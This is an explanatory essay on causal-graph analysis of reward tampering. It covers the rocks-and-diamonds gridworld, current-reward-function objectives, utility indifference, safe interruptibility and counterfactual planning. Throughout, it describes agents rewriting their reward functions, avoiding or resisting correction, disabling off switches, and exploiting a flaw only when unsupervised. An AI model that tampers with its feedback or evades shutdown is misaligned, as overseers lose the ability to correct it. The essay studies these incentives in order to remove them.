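# Causal-graph designs that remove the incentive to tamper with feedback

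## What is tampering, and how does a causal graph show that it pays?

Reward tampering occurs when a machine-learning system that learns from feedback, called an agent, raises its score by interfering with whatever produces the score instead of doing its task. Engineers can respond by locking the agent out of the scoring machinery, or by changing what the agent optimizes so that interference gains it nothing even if it can reach the machinery. The theory of these redesigned objectives relies on causal graphs, which are diagrams whose arrows show what influences what. Much of this theory comes from Tom Everitt and his collaborators at DeepMind.

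### The reward process

The usual setting is reinforcement learning (RL). At each time step, the agent takes an action, the world moves from its current state to a new one, and the agent receives a number called its reward. A policy is a rule that picks an action based on the available information, and an RL algorithm searches for the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards. The standard formal model is the Markov decision process. It has states S₁, S₂, …, actions A₁, A₂, …, a reward Rₜ for each state, and transition probabilities T(Sₜ₊₁ | Sₜ, Aₜ), under which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

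A working system needs some mechanism to compute the reward, which a textbook problem takes as given. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this mechanism the reward process. It typically contains a program that turns information about the state into a number (the reward function), the sensors that supply that information, and often a channel through which people correct or retrain the program. These parts exist in the physical world, where an agent may be able to influence them. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, make this point about reward functions, which are stored on a computer, and about people's preferences, which are in their heads. Tampering becomes possible when the agent acts in the environment where the reward process runs, which an agent in a sealed simulator normally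 does not.

The intended reward is what the designers want to reward, the implemented reward is what the running reward function actually rewards, and the observed reward is the number that reaches the agent. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one. Their program rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm collected that reward by flipping the red block over. The observed reward matched the implemented reward, but both differed from the intended one.

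The observed reward is Rₜ = R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where the parameter Θₜ specifies the reward function in force at time t. The intended reward is R(Sₜ; Θ∗), where Θ∗ specifies the function the designers would have liked to install. The subscript on Θₜ indicates that the implemented reward function can change while the agent is at work.

### Tampering and gaming

An agent tampers when it influences the reward process in ways that the designers did not intend. The most direct target is the reward function. Some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could in principle use it to rewrite the score. Many writers call tampering with the reward function wireheading, after experiments such as the one in 1954 in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats kept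 pressing the button that activated the electrodes and forgot to eat and sleep.

Designers often train reward functions on human judgments instead of writing them by hand. Feedback tampering means influencing those judgments or the updates that carry them. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own, with a reward function that always gives the maximum reward. An agent can also corrupt the reward function's inputs without changing the function or its training data. For example, a self-driving car could exploit a fault in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

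The Lego arm did none of these things, and its reward function stayed the same. The boat in the game Coast Runners also left its reward function unchanged. It circled forever through the same green blocks because hitting them earned points, and never finished the race. Everitt and colleagues exclude such "gaming" of a flawed but intact reward function from their definition of tampering. A better reward function can fix gaming, but it doesn't prevent tampering, since the agent can replace a perfect function as easily as a poor one. An objective that removes every reason to tamper doesn't fix gaming, because the agent still optimizes whatever mistakes the function contains.

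The border is less sharp than these cases suggest. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' examples, a simulated hand that had to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that the human evaluator believed it had succeeded. They classify this as inaccurate feedback, though one could also describe it as an agent corrupting the judgments that train its reward function. The 2021 paper settles such questions by what the designers assumed. They expect the implemented reward function to eventually match the intended one if certain conditions hold, for instance that the agent leaves the source code alone and does not interfere with the people who give feedback. Tampering with the reward function means influencing it by making one of those conditions fail. So nobody can detect tampering from states and transitions alone. Someone also has to specify which part of the world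 counts as the reward function and which ways of changing it are legitimate.

Publications also use these terms differently. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as one kind of specification gaming, while Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, treat gaming and tampering as two kinds of reward hacking. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) divides tampering into wireheading, feedback tampering and input tampering, which is close to the division above. The distinction between gaming and tampering also matters for evidence about current systems. Every frontier model tested in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) exploited flawed specifications. In contrast, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reports that language models Anthropic trained on increasingly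 gameable tasks went on to rewrite their own reward functions in fewer than one per cent of cases.

### Reading a causal influence diagram

To tell whether tampering benefits an agent, we need a picture of how its actions affect its reward. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) uses ordinary causal graphs to show this. Later work uses causal influence diagrams, which add separate symbols for choices and goals. Researchers are still developing models of this kind, and *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists reward tampering among its applications.

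A causal influence diagram is a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows never form a cycle. Square nodes are the agent's decisions. Diamond-shaped nodes are its utilities, whose expected sum it maximizes; in RL these are the rewards. Round nodes, called chance nodes, are all the other variables. An arrow into a round or diamond node represents causal influence. An arrow into a decision, usually dotted, is an information link, which means the agent knows that variable when it decides. A policy can depend only on variables with a link into the decision.

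The graph specifies only the structure. A full model also includes a probability distribution for each round and diamond node, conditional on the nodes with arrows into it. The agent's policy sets the values of the decision nodes.

One example is a recommender system that selects posts and earns utility from clicks. In its causal graph, an arrow runs from the posts to the clicks, since people click on what interests them. Another runs from the posts to the user's later opinions, and a third from those opinions to the clicks. The system can therefore earn clicks by showing posts that interest the user, or by making the user more excitable and easier to predict.

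An instrumental goal is an event that the agent can cause and that raises its reward. In the diagram, influencing X can therefore be an instrumental goal only if X lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. The user's later opinions lie on such a path, but the opinions the user held before seeing the posts do not, because no arrow leads from the posts to them. The recommender cannot influence those earlier opinions, even if doing so would be useful.

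In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved a precise version of this rule for diagrams with one decision. X(d) is the value that X would take under decision d, and U(X(d)) is the utility that would follow if d affected the world only through X. There is an "instrumental control incentive" on X if, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X(d)) differs from the expected value of U, given what the agent observes. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive version, in which the agent holds two copies of its decision, one acting only through X and the other through every other route. The incentive exists if the first copy affects utility.

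According to the theorem, a diagram admits such an incentive if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility. The "only if" part holds because X(d) is the same for every d if there is no path from the decision to X, and changing X does not change the utility if there is no path from X to the utility. In either case the two expectations are equal, so there is no incentive.

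If every path from X to a utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative about something else. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends a calorie intake based on a step count, and whose utility is the user's fitness. Physical activity affects fitness directly, so the system would benefit from controlling it. The step count affects fitness only through the recommendation. The system would therefore benefit from better tracker firmware, which would make the count more accurate, but an inflated count would only make its recommendation worse. In this example, the system can't change the firmware, which is set before it makes its decision. An agent that acts repeatedly may well be able to alter what it will observe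 later, and its designers can use the same reasoning to work out what kind of alteration could benefit it.

The information rule is valuable for feedback. If human corrections can affect an agent's utility only through the agent's later choices, falsifying them does not in itself benefit the agent, because it would be misleading itself. The agent still has a reason to obtain more or clearer corrections, and the rule does not guarantee that it will do so by acceptable means.

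With either rule, a causal influence diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot prove that one is present. A missing path proves that one variable cannot depend on another, but a path shows only that it could, because the probabilities attached to the nodes may still make the two independent. The "if" part of the theorem proves only that some set of probabilities consistent with the diagram would create the incentive, and the system being studied may have different ones.

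Even when the graph shows no incentive to influence X, an optimal policy may still disturb X as a side effect, which the theorem doesn't cover. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. More seriously, every missing arrow is an assumption about the world. If a designer draws Super Mario without an arrow from the controller to the scoring code, the graph is wrong and its conclusion can't be relied on.

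Incentives are also harder to analyze when there are several decisions or several agents. One can treat a whole policy as a single decision, which makes it unclear which action carries which incentive, or hold all other decisions fixed, which is unrealistic when other agents adapt. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an actor-critic architecture, in which the actor chooses actions to get high scores from the critic, and the critic learns to predict reward. The actor behaves as though it had an incentive to control the state, even though it has none under the single-agent criterion.

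### Rocks and diamonds

The running example of the 2021 reward-tampering paper is a gridworld, a small board on which the agent moves from square to square. It contains rocks and diamonds, which the agent can push, and a goal area. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks. Two parameters, each either −1 or +1, make up the implemented reward function:

observed reward = (diamond parameter × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock parameter × rocks in the goal area)

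The intended reward parameters are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The game starts with the wrong setting, which rewards rocks instead of diamonds. A user occupies one square, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values. Each parameter also has a square that flips its sign when the agent steps on it. The designers rely on the agent to visit the user's square and avoid the parameter squares, but the rules of the game don't enforce either.

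The causal influence diagram of this game adds the nodes Θ₁, Θ₂ and Θ₃ to that of an ordinary Markov decision process. These nodes represent the parameters of the implemented reward function at successive times. The designers want the agent to earn its reward by changing the positions of the objects. Its first action A₁ can do this, and the positions determine later rewards along the paths A₁ → S₂ → R₂ and A₁ → S₂ → S₃ → R₃. But A₁ can also change the parameters, which affect the reward along the path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. Because the later reward function lies on a path from a decision to a utility, the diagram does not rule out an incentive to tamper with it.

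Whether the incentive is real depends on the numbers. If the initial function already gave every state the maximum reward, the agent would have nothing to gain and the path would be idle. Here the numbers are unfavourable. The published grid contains one diamond and two rocks. Suppose that the agent has time to push any of them into the goal area and that the episode is long enough to repay the detours. The formula then gives these rewards for each time step at the end:

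| Course of action | Diamond parameter | Rock parameter | Observed reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, bring the diamond | +1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoid the user, bring both rocks | −1 | +1 | 2 | −2 |
| Avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter, bring everything | +1 | +1 | 3 | −1 |

A standard RL agent maximizes the expected sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), and it can influence both the state Sₜ and the reward parameters Θₜ. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal agent therefore sets both parameters to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds. The agent needs no motive beyond maximizing reward, because avoiding the correction yields more reward than accepting it, and rewriting the reward function yields even more.

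Trained agents find such strategies too. Everitt and colleagues ran a standard RL agent in an older variant of the environment, modelled on the puzzle game "Baba Is You", where words on the board determine what earns reward and the agent can push the words around. Rocks outnumber diamonds there, so the agent can earn the most reward by pushing the reward word first and then gathering rocks. It quickly learned to do this. Its reward curve looked excellent, and only a separate measure of how well it collected diamonds revealed the problem. Because this is a toy environment with the reward function in plain view, the result confirms the logic of the diagram but gives little idea of how often a larger system would find a similar opportunity.

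### Isolating the reward process or changing the objective

The path A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂ has two arrows, and removing either one breaks it. Stuart Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle", which the 2019 paper on influence diagrams analyses, uses both kinds of removal. A question-answering system that is rewarded for correct predictions has an incentive to make its predictions come true. If investors trust it, for example, a forecast of bankruptcy can bankrupt a company. Armstrong's design tosses a coin after each question. On heads, people read the answer but the reward is always zero, so the state of the world no longer affects the reward. On tails, the system is rewarded for accuracy but nobody reads the answer, so the answer can't affect the world it is predicting.

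Isolating the reward process means removing the arrow from the action to the reward function. Engineers can encrypt the program, move it out of reach, or check one copy of the feedback against another. *REALab* (2020), which presents a simulated test environment for tampering, supports several such measures and notes that tampering requires feedback mechanisms that are at least somewhat insecure. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation to hold indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way round most defences, though nobody has shown at what level of capability a given defence would fail. The gridworld shows a problem that would remain even if isolation held. The agent's visit to the user also changes the reward function, and the designers want it to. Blocking every influence of A₁ on Θ₂ would prevent this correction as well as tampering.

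Changing the objective removes the arrow from the later reward function to the reward that the agent optimizes. The agent can still reach the parameter squares, but gains nothing by doing so. It is also easier to be sure that this arrow is absent than that the agent cannot tamper, because the designer largely chooses what the agent maximizes, whereas whether an agent can break into a computer is an empirical question. Everitt and colleagues call their design principles robust to arbitrary increases in capability with respect to tampering. This claim holds only under the assumptions in each diagram, and only if the system actually optimizes the objective the designer wrote down.

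*Causal Machine Learning* summarizes the published solutions as ways of removing causal links. One way is to use the current version of a variable, so at time 1 the agent judges every future state by Θ₁, its current reward function, and ignores Θ₂ and Θ₃. Because Θ₁ was set before the agent acted, no arrow can run from A₁ to it. The drawback is that the agent may start a project under one reward function and undo it under the next.

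The designer can also tie the reward to a hidden variable that the agent cannot influence, such as what the user wants, or what the user would have said had the agent behaved differently. Feedback is then evidence about that variable, and the information rule applies to the feedback. Hidden variables are harder to specify than visible ones, and optimizing for them takes more computation.

Another design separates the action the agent takes from the action the feedback scores. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes experiments in which the distance between two movable blocks stores the feedback, so an agent can corrupt its own score by moving a block. In decoupled approval, the agent takes one action and receives a supervisor's rating of another, drawn independently. An action that moves the blocks therefore gets no credit for the rating it corrupts.

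Finally, the designer can leave the path that runs through tampering out of the objective. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt label parts of the state "delicate" if the agent should not use them as a means to an end, and count only the effects on reward that don't pass through those parts. In the gridworld, such an objective would count A₁'s effect on reward through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, but not through the parameters.

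## What if the agent judges its plans by its present reward function?

In the rocks-and-diamonds game, tampering benefits a standard RL agent because the reward function in force at each later time step determines the reward for that step. At time k, the agent looks for the plan with the largest expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₘ),

where m is the last time step. In current-RF optimization (RF stands for reward function), the agent instead maximizes the expected value of

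R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + … + R(Sₘ; Θₖ).

Only the subscripts on Θ have changed. The agent now scores every predicted state with the reward function it has while planning. Setting both parameters to +1 does not directly benefit the agent, because it judges the resulting states by the old parameters. It also cannot change Θₖ, because Θₖ precedes its action.

Everitt and colleagues think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to meet this problem and propose this solution. In 2007 he described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is worthwhile. The proof must use the machine's present utility function, which plays the role of the reward function here. Daniel Dewey discussed the same idea in 2011, as did Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring. In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Bill Hibbard proved that an agent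 of this type won't modify its utility function if it only makes changes that strictly increase expected value.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a chess-playing agent whose text interface has a bug. The agent can type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. If the agent values each future by the utility function it will have then, typing the command is optimal. In the worst case, it would then care only about surviving to keep its perfect score. If it values the future by its present function, which rewards winning, the command is a bad move, because its future self would have no reason to play well. The result does not cover an agent that corrupts the chess program to report wins that never happened.

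### Plans that reverse themselves

Under the new objective, the agent may maximize a different sum at each step, because k increases with every step. Suppose it starts with a function that rewards rocks and spends some time pushing them into the goal area. The user then corrects the function so that it penalizes rocks, and the agent pushes them out again to make room for diamonds. Each action was optimal under the function in force at the time, but together they waste effort. This kind of reversal is called time-inconsistency (TI).

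The agent can respond to time-inconsistency (TI) in two ways. A TI-considering agent takes into account that it will choose later actions using later reward functions. A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it would always use its present one. Both score outcomes by Θₖ. They differ only in how they predict outcomes, and this difference determines whether the agent accepts correction.

### Planning around one's later selves

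A TI-considering agent has to predict what it will do under reward functions it doesn't yet have. It can do this by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first. Take an episode with two actions, A₁ and A₂. For every combination of a state S₂ and reward parameters Θ₂, the agent works out which A₂ would score best according to Θ₂. This gives it a table of its future behaviour. It then considers each possible A₁, predicts the S₂ and Θ₂ that would follow, looks up the resulting A₂, and predicts S₃. Finally, it scores S₂ and S₃ by Θ₁ and chooses the A₁ with the highest expected total. In a longer episode, it works backwards through all the steps the same way.

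Everitt and colleagues draw this as an influence diagram with one agent for each time step. The diagram no longer has an arrow from Θ₂ to the first agent's reward, since that agent scores everything by Θ₁. But the longer path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃ remains. The agent can influence its own later behaviour by influencing the later reward function, and that behaviour affects the states it cares about now.

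The agent does best to use this path to keep its later self working towards its present goal. A function that gives every state the maximum reward would be useless, because the later self would then have no reason to fetch anything. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems would tend to preserve their goals for this reason. According to Everitt and colleagues, the argument holds if the reward function meets three assumptions, discussed below. Preserving the function is then the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have concerning it.

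"Preserve" here means that the agent gains from a new function if every policy that is optimal under it is also optimal under the old one. The agent could double all the rewards, for example, because this wouldn't change its choice of actions. The 2016 paper contains a similar theorem about agents that can rewrite their own policies. If the initial policy takes self-modification into account and is optimal by the present utility function, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally by that original function, but only in the situations the agent actually reaches. A modified policy could still contain bad instructions for situations that never arise.

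In the rocks-and-diamonds game, a TI-considering agent avoids the parameter squares, as the designers hoped. It also avoids the user and gathers rocks, because meeting the user would turn its later self into a diamond collector, which is bad by its present reward function. If the designers had installed the right function at the start, the same reasoning would have led the agent to protect it.

### Planning as if nothing will change

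At time t, a TI-ignoring agent chooses its action as if it would also control every later action and would never observe the later reward functions. In reality, it plans again at the next step, using whatever reward function it has by then.

The algorithm is shorter than backward induction. The agent considers each possible policy, predicts the states that would follow if it kept to that policy, and adds up their rewards according to Θₜ. It then takes the first action of the best policy. It doesn't need to predict future reward functions or how its later selves would respond to them. In the diagram of this objective, no path runs from Θ₂ to any reward the agent is maximizing, so the agent has no instrumental goal to preserve or change Θ₂.

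The table compares three courses of action under each objective. As before, the scores are rewards per time step at the end of a long episode, and the initial function gives −1 for the diamond and +1 for each rock.

| First moves | What the agent then does | Standard objective | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk past the user | Brings the diamond | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Avoid the user | Brings both rocks | 2 | 2 | 2 |
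| Avoid the user, flip the diamond parameter | Brings everything | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The standard agent chooses the last row and the TI-considering agent the middle one. For the TI-ignoring agent, all three rows score the same, because it expects to bring both rocks whatever happens to the parameters, so it takes the shortest route. In the published grid, a wall blocks the agent's way to the right and the user stands directly below the agent. Going around the user takes at least two extra steps, and since rewards accumulate at every time step, a delay lowers the total. So the agent walks straight over the user's square. The user corrects the parameters, and from the next step on, the agent plans with a function that rewards diamonds.

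This is the behaviour the designers wanted, but it depends partly on the map. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would head directly for the rocks and never receive the correction. If a parameter square lay on the shortest route, the agent would step on it. The design guarantees that the agent gains nothing by influencing its reward function, but the agent may still influence it by accident.

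### Three assumptions about the reward function

These claims depend on certain arrows being absent from the diagrams. Everitt and colleagues list three assumptions that justify leaving those arrows out, and note that many real settings won't fully satisfy the assumptions.

The reward function must be private, which means it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. This condition fails if others can inspect the agent's code and respond to it. Suppose a trading partner cooperates only with agents whose reward functions reward cooperation. An agent could then do better by its present reward function if it rewrote that function to gain the partner's cooperation. The diagram would need an arrow from the reward function to a later state, and both types of agent would have a reason to tamper.

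The reward function must also be state-based, meaning that it scores states of the world without regard to which reward function is in force at the time. If the game's initial function gave a bonus for every step on which the rock parameter was +1, an agent judging the future by that function would have a direct reason to keep the parameter there. Ignoring time-inconsistency wouldn't remove that reason, because the present function's score would depend on which function was in force later.

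Finally, the reward function must be uninformative about how the world works. Once the agent knows the current state and its action, knowing the reward functions should not improve its prediction of the next state. Suppose a user changes a warehouse robot's function to penalize a certain corridor because the floor there is weak. The robot can learn something about the floor from the change, and that information is useful under its old function too. Everitt and colleagues point out that a TI-considering agent might then tamper with its function to learn from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as though it will never see its later reward functions.

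### The costs of preserving and of ignoring

A TI-considering agent resists correction, which is a serious fault if the designers expect to make mistakes. Everitt, Filan and colleagues note that if an agent's utility function is supposed to improve as it learns from people, the agent will also have an incentive to modify itself so that it stops learning. It may also stop itself from exploring. Agents sometimes have to try apparently inferior actions to test their model of the world, but doing so usually lowers expected utility by their present estimate.

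A TI-ignoring agent accepts correction but does nothing to obtain it. It will not seek out a user who is about to fix its reward function, repair the channel through which updates arrive, or stop a third party from installing a malicious function. It also doesn't plan for updates it could easily predict. Even if it knows its goal will change from rocks to diamonds tomorrow, it will spend today on rocks, and it will destroy a diamond if that gets a rock into place sooner. Agents that treat their goal as a hidden fact can plan for such updates.

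The 2016 and 2021 papers evaluate this indifference differently. Everitt, Filan and colleagues call agents that overlook the effects of self-modification "ignorant" and treat them as faulty, since they might damage their own circuits or adopt a terrible policy without counting it as a loss. They conclude that only agents that anticipate these effects and judge them by the present function are safe from harmful self-modification. The 2021 paper presents TI-ignoring agents as a legitimate design and argues that the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The papers disagree because they make different assumptions about the initial function. The 2016 paper measures performance by that function and assumes that it captures what the designers want, which makes preserving it good.

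### Utility indifference

TI-ignoring agents belong to an older family of proposals for making an agent indifferent to human intervention. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, describes an AI whose overseer has a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it if it turns against people. The threat alone doesn't make the AI safe, because it can take control of the explosives or the overseer. Armstrong proposed making the AI indifferent, so that it would gain nothing from taking control.

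The usual method is compensation. Suppose an agent expects a utility of 10 if it keeps working and 2 if someone shuts it down, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If the designers add 8 to its utility whenever a shutdown occurs, both outcomes are worth 10 and the agent no longer has that reason. The designers must calculate the amount carefully, because adding more than 8 would give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown.

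It also matters when one calculates the compensating reward. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version, which gives the agent the reward it would expect to earn once it has reached the situation where the button can be used. But reaching that situation may itself reduce the agent's reward, and the compensation doesn't make up for this. The agent may therefore avoid the button, or turn itself into an agent that has no button. A better version gives the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

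Even perfect compensation only makes an agent indifferent to correction, and corrigibility requires more. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though a rational agent would by default have reasons to resist. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three conditions for a switch that changes an agent's utility function: the agent should not want to prevent people from pressing it, should not want to cause them to press it, and should want to keep it working. TI-ignoring optimization satisfies the first two conditions, given its assumptions. It fails the third because an agent that gains nothing from a switch has no reason to maintain it. Soares and colleagues also want an agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to any new subsystems it builds. According to *New paper* (2014),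 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of their work, nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all their requirements.

*'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) collects several techniques and illustrates them with a robot at a concert. At the entrance, the robot hands out wristbands to people who are old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it earns +1 for serving someone with a wristband and −1 for serving someone without. A human checks one attendee in a hundred, and the robot loses 1 if it made the wrong decision about that person. Each task works well on its own, but together they lead the robot to give everybody a wristband, because it loses 0.01 on average for a wrong wristband and earns 1 for serving a drink to the wearer. The designers want the reward for serving drinks to depend on the wristband without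 giving the robot a reason to manipulate who has one.

One of their goals, "seamless transition", is very close to TI-ignoring optimization. The agent moves from one reward function to another, but until then it acts as though it did not anticipate the change. Another goal, "effective disbelief", makes an agent behave as though some event could never happen, without changing its beliefs. For example, if an agent receives the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads, it can ignore that case and bet on tails at any odds. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, whose reward is zero whenever people read its answer, works the same way. The method requires an event whose probability the agent cannot influence, such as a coin toss. It would not work for the user's correction in the gridworld, because the agent can decide whether to walk past the user.

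### Which learning algorithms ignore intervention

These agents all plan with a model of the world. Many RL agents have no such model and learn from trial and error, so their designers can't simply program them to ignore future changes. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some learning algorithms ignore intervention anyway. They studied interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy with another, and called an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act in the way that would be optimal if it were never interrupted. Q-learning, a common algorithm, has this property, and another, Sarsa, can be modified to have it.

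*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extended this result to any rule that can change the action the policy chose before it is executed. The rule can depend on the whole policy, so the result covers a supervisor who inspects an agent before letting it proceed. In the paper's influence diagram, an arrow runs from the rule to the policy. *Discovering Agents* (2022) offers a clearer diagram, in which each decision affects the next state only through a separate node for the executed action, and the agent observes the state but not the modification. An algorithm can thus adapt to overrides through training even if the agent never sees them happen.

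The algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of the next state. Q-learning stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, its estimate of the total reward that will follow. After every step, it moves this number towards

reward + γ × (the highest Q-value available in the next state),

where γ is a discount factor below 1. The formula uses the best next action, regardless of whether a supervisor will let the agent take it. Overrides therefore leave no trace in the estimate. Sarsa replaces the best next action with a sampled one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish "virtual" Sarsa, which samples the action from the agent's policy before any override, from "empirical" Sarsa, which uses the action that was actually executed. They also tested an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by the total reward they earn.

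Q-learning and virtual Sarsa provably converge to the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever overrode the agent. Empirical Sarsa, when it converges, accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of its current action. An evolution strategy searches for the policy that earns the most reward with all overrides included. The convergence proofs cover agents that store a separate value for every state and action. They also require every action to be executed in every state again and again, which overrides can prevent.

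In one experiment, Langlois and Everitt let an agent choose between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality. The reward function has a flaw that the agent can exploit. In the simulation, honest completion earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1; in reality, these earn 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. They also tested the algorithms in two small gridworlds. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might otherwise stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its actions become random.

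| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes honestly | Exploits | Yes | No |

In the simulation experiment, each algorithm made the same choices in all 100 training runs. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor caught them every time and they earned −3. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where it earned 1, less than the 2 it could have earned in reality without exploiting the flaw. The evolution strategy behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, which earned it 3, the highest possible reward. Langlois and Everitt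 consider the agents with the lowest reward arguably preferable, since their failures reveal the flaw to the supervisor.

On-policy algorithms learn the value of the policy they are following. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, yet it behaves like Q-learning, which is off-policy. The important distinction is therefore not between on-policy and off-policy algorithms, as earlier researchers had suspected.

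The whisky results show the same trade-off as the "ignorant" agents of 2016. An algorithm that ignores a supervisor's override also ignores damage to its own ability to act. A designer can sometimes avoid this by recording the action the agent chose while drunk, rather than the random action that replaced it. Q-learning then treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. This works only when the replacement depends solely on the state and the action the policy chose there.

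Everitt and colleagues infer that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some versions of Sarsa naturally TI-considering. The experiments support this only by analogy, since they involved overridden actions and not changes to a reward function. Q-learning is also not enough on its own. A Q-learner that trains on observed reward in the rocks-and-diamonds game will still learn to flip the parameters, because they are part of the state and affect the rewards it receives. The designers also have to make it score later states with its present reward function, and training on this hypothetical objective may be harder than training on observed rewards.

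### Planning in a world without updates

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds the false assumption into the agent's model of the world. He draws two diagrams for each agent. One shows the "learning world", the environment in which the agent acts and gathers data. The other shows the "planning world", a model that the agent constructs from those data and uses to choose its actions. Holtman deliberately makes the planning world wrong in one respect, whereas most designers try to make it as accurate as possible.

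His example is an agent with an input terminal through which people can send it improved reward functions. The present function counts new paperclips. The agent can either make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to install a function that gives a reward of 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. If the planning world is accurate, including how the terminal determines future rewards, the agent installs the new function. The reward is so large that even a 1% chance of winning a fight for the terminal would justify starting one.

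Holtman then redraws the arrows in the planning world so that the terminal's present signal determines all future rewards, and removes the arrows from the terminal to the agent's later actions. Installing the enormous reward function now has no effect on any planned reward, while making paperclips still earns 10, so the agent makes paperclips. In the learning world the terminal still works, and when people send a new reward function, the agent builds a new planning world around it. This is TI-ignoring current-RF optimization in a different notation, which has the advantage of showing exactly where the agent's model differs from reality.

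It also makes the remaining risks easier to find. The agent is indifferent to the signal from the terminal, but it could still turn the terminal's metal and electronic parts into paperclips or spare components. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a nearby supply of materials that is easier to obtain. A similar problem affects a stop button that has no effect in the planning world. The agent gains nothing directly by blocking the button. But if it considers threatening people to make them produce paperclips, its model may predict that the threats will work better once nobody can reach the button, which would make blocking it part of the plan.

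The false assumption can also distort the agent's predictions about people. In the planning world, people discover that the terminal no longer changes what the agent does. Holtman reports simulations in which they respond by physically attacking the agent. The agent chooses its real actions using this model, so it could prepare for an attack by people whose terminal still works.

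## When can an agent steer what it learns about its goal?

A current-RF agent pursues the reward function it has now, so it either resists a better one or does nothing to obtain it. Designers can instead have the agent find out which reward function is correct, and score it by the function it ends up learning. Such an agent has a reason to plan for corrections. It may also have a reason to influence them, because learning an easier goal leads to a higher score.

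In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) worked out when an agent can profit from steering what it learns about its goal. They consider an agent with only "one life", which learns its reward function while maximizing it. Such an agent can try to increase its reward by influencing what people tell it about its goal.

### Two causal graphs

The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this n times. The full record, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ, is a complete history h. The agent's policy π determines its actions, and the environment μ determines the probability of each observation, which may depend on everything that came before. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, but it starts with a prior probability for each possible environment. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history.

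A learning process ρ is a rule that gives each reward function a probability, based on the complete history. In symbols, this is ρ(R | h). The definition requires nothing else, so it covers an agent that infers a person's wishes from long observation, and also one that writes down a goal of its own and adopts it. The agent chooses the policy with the highest value:

value of π = sum over h of P(h | π) × [sum over R of ρ(R | h) × R(h)]

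In this formula, the reward function scores the history, but the history also determines which reward function is used. An agent can therefore raise its score by achieving more or by producing a history that selects a function that gives higher scores.

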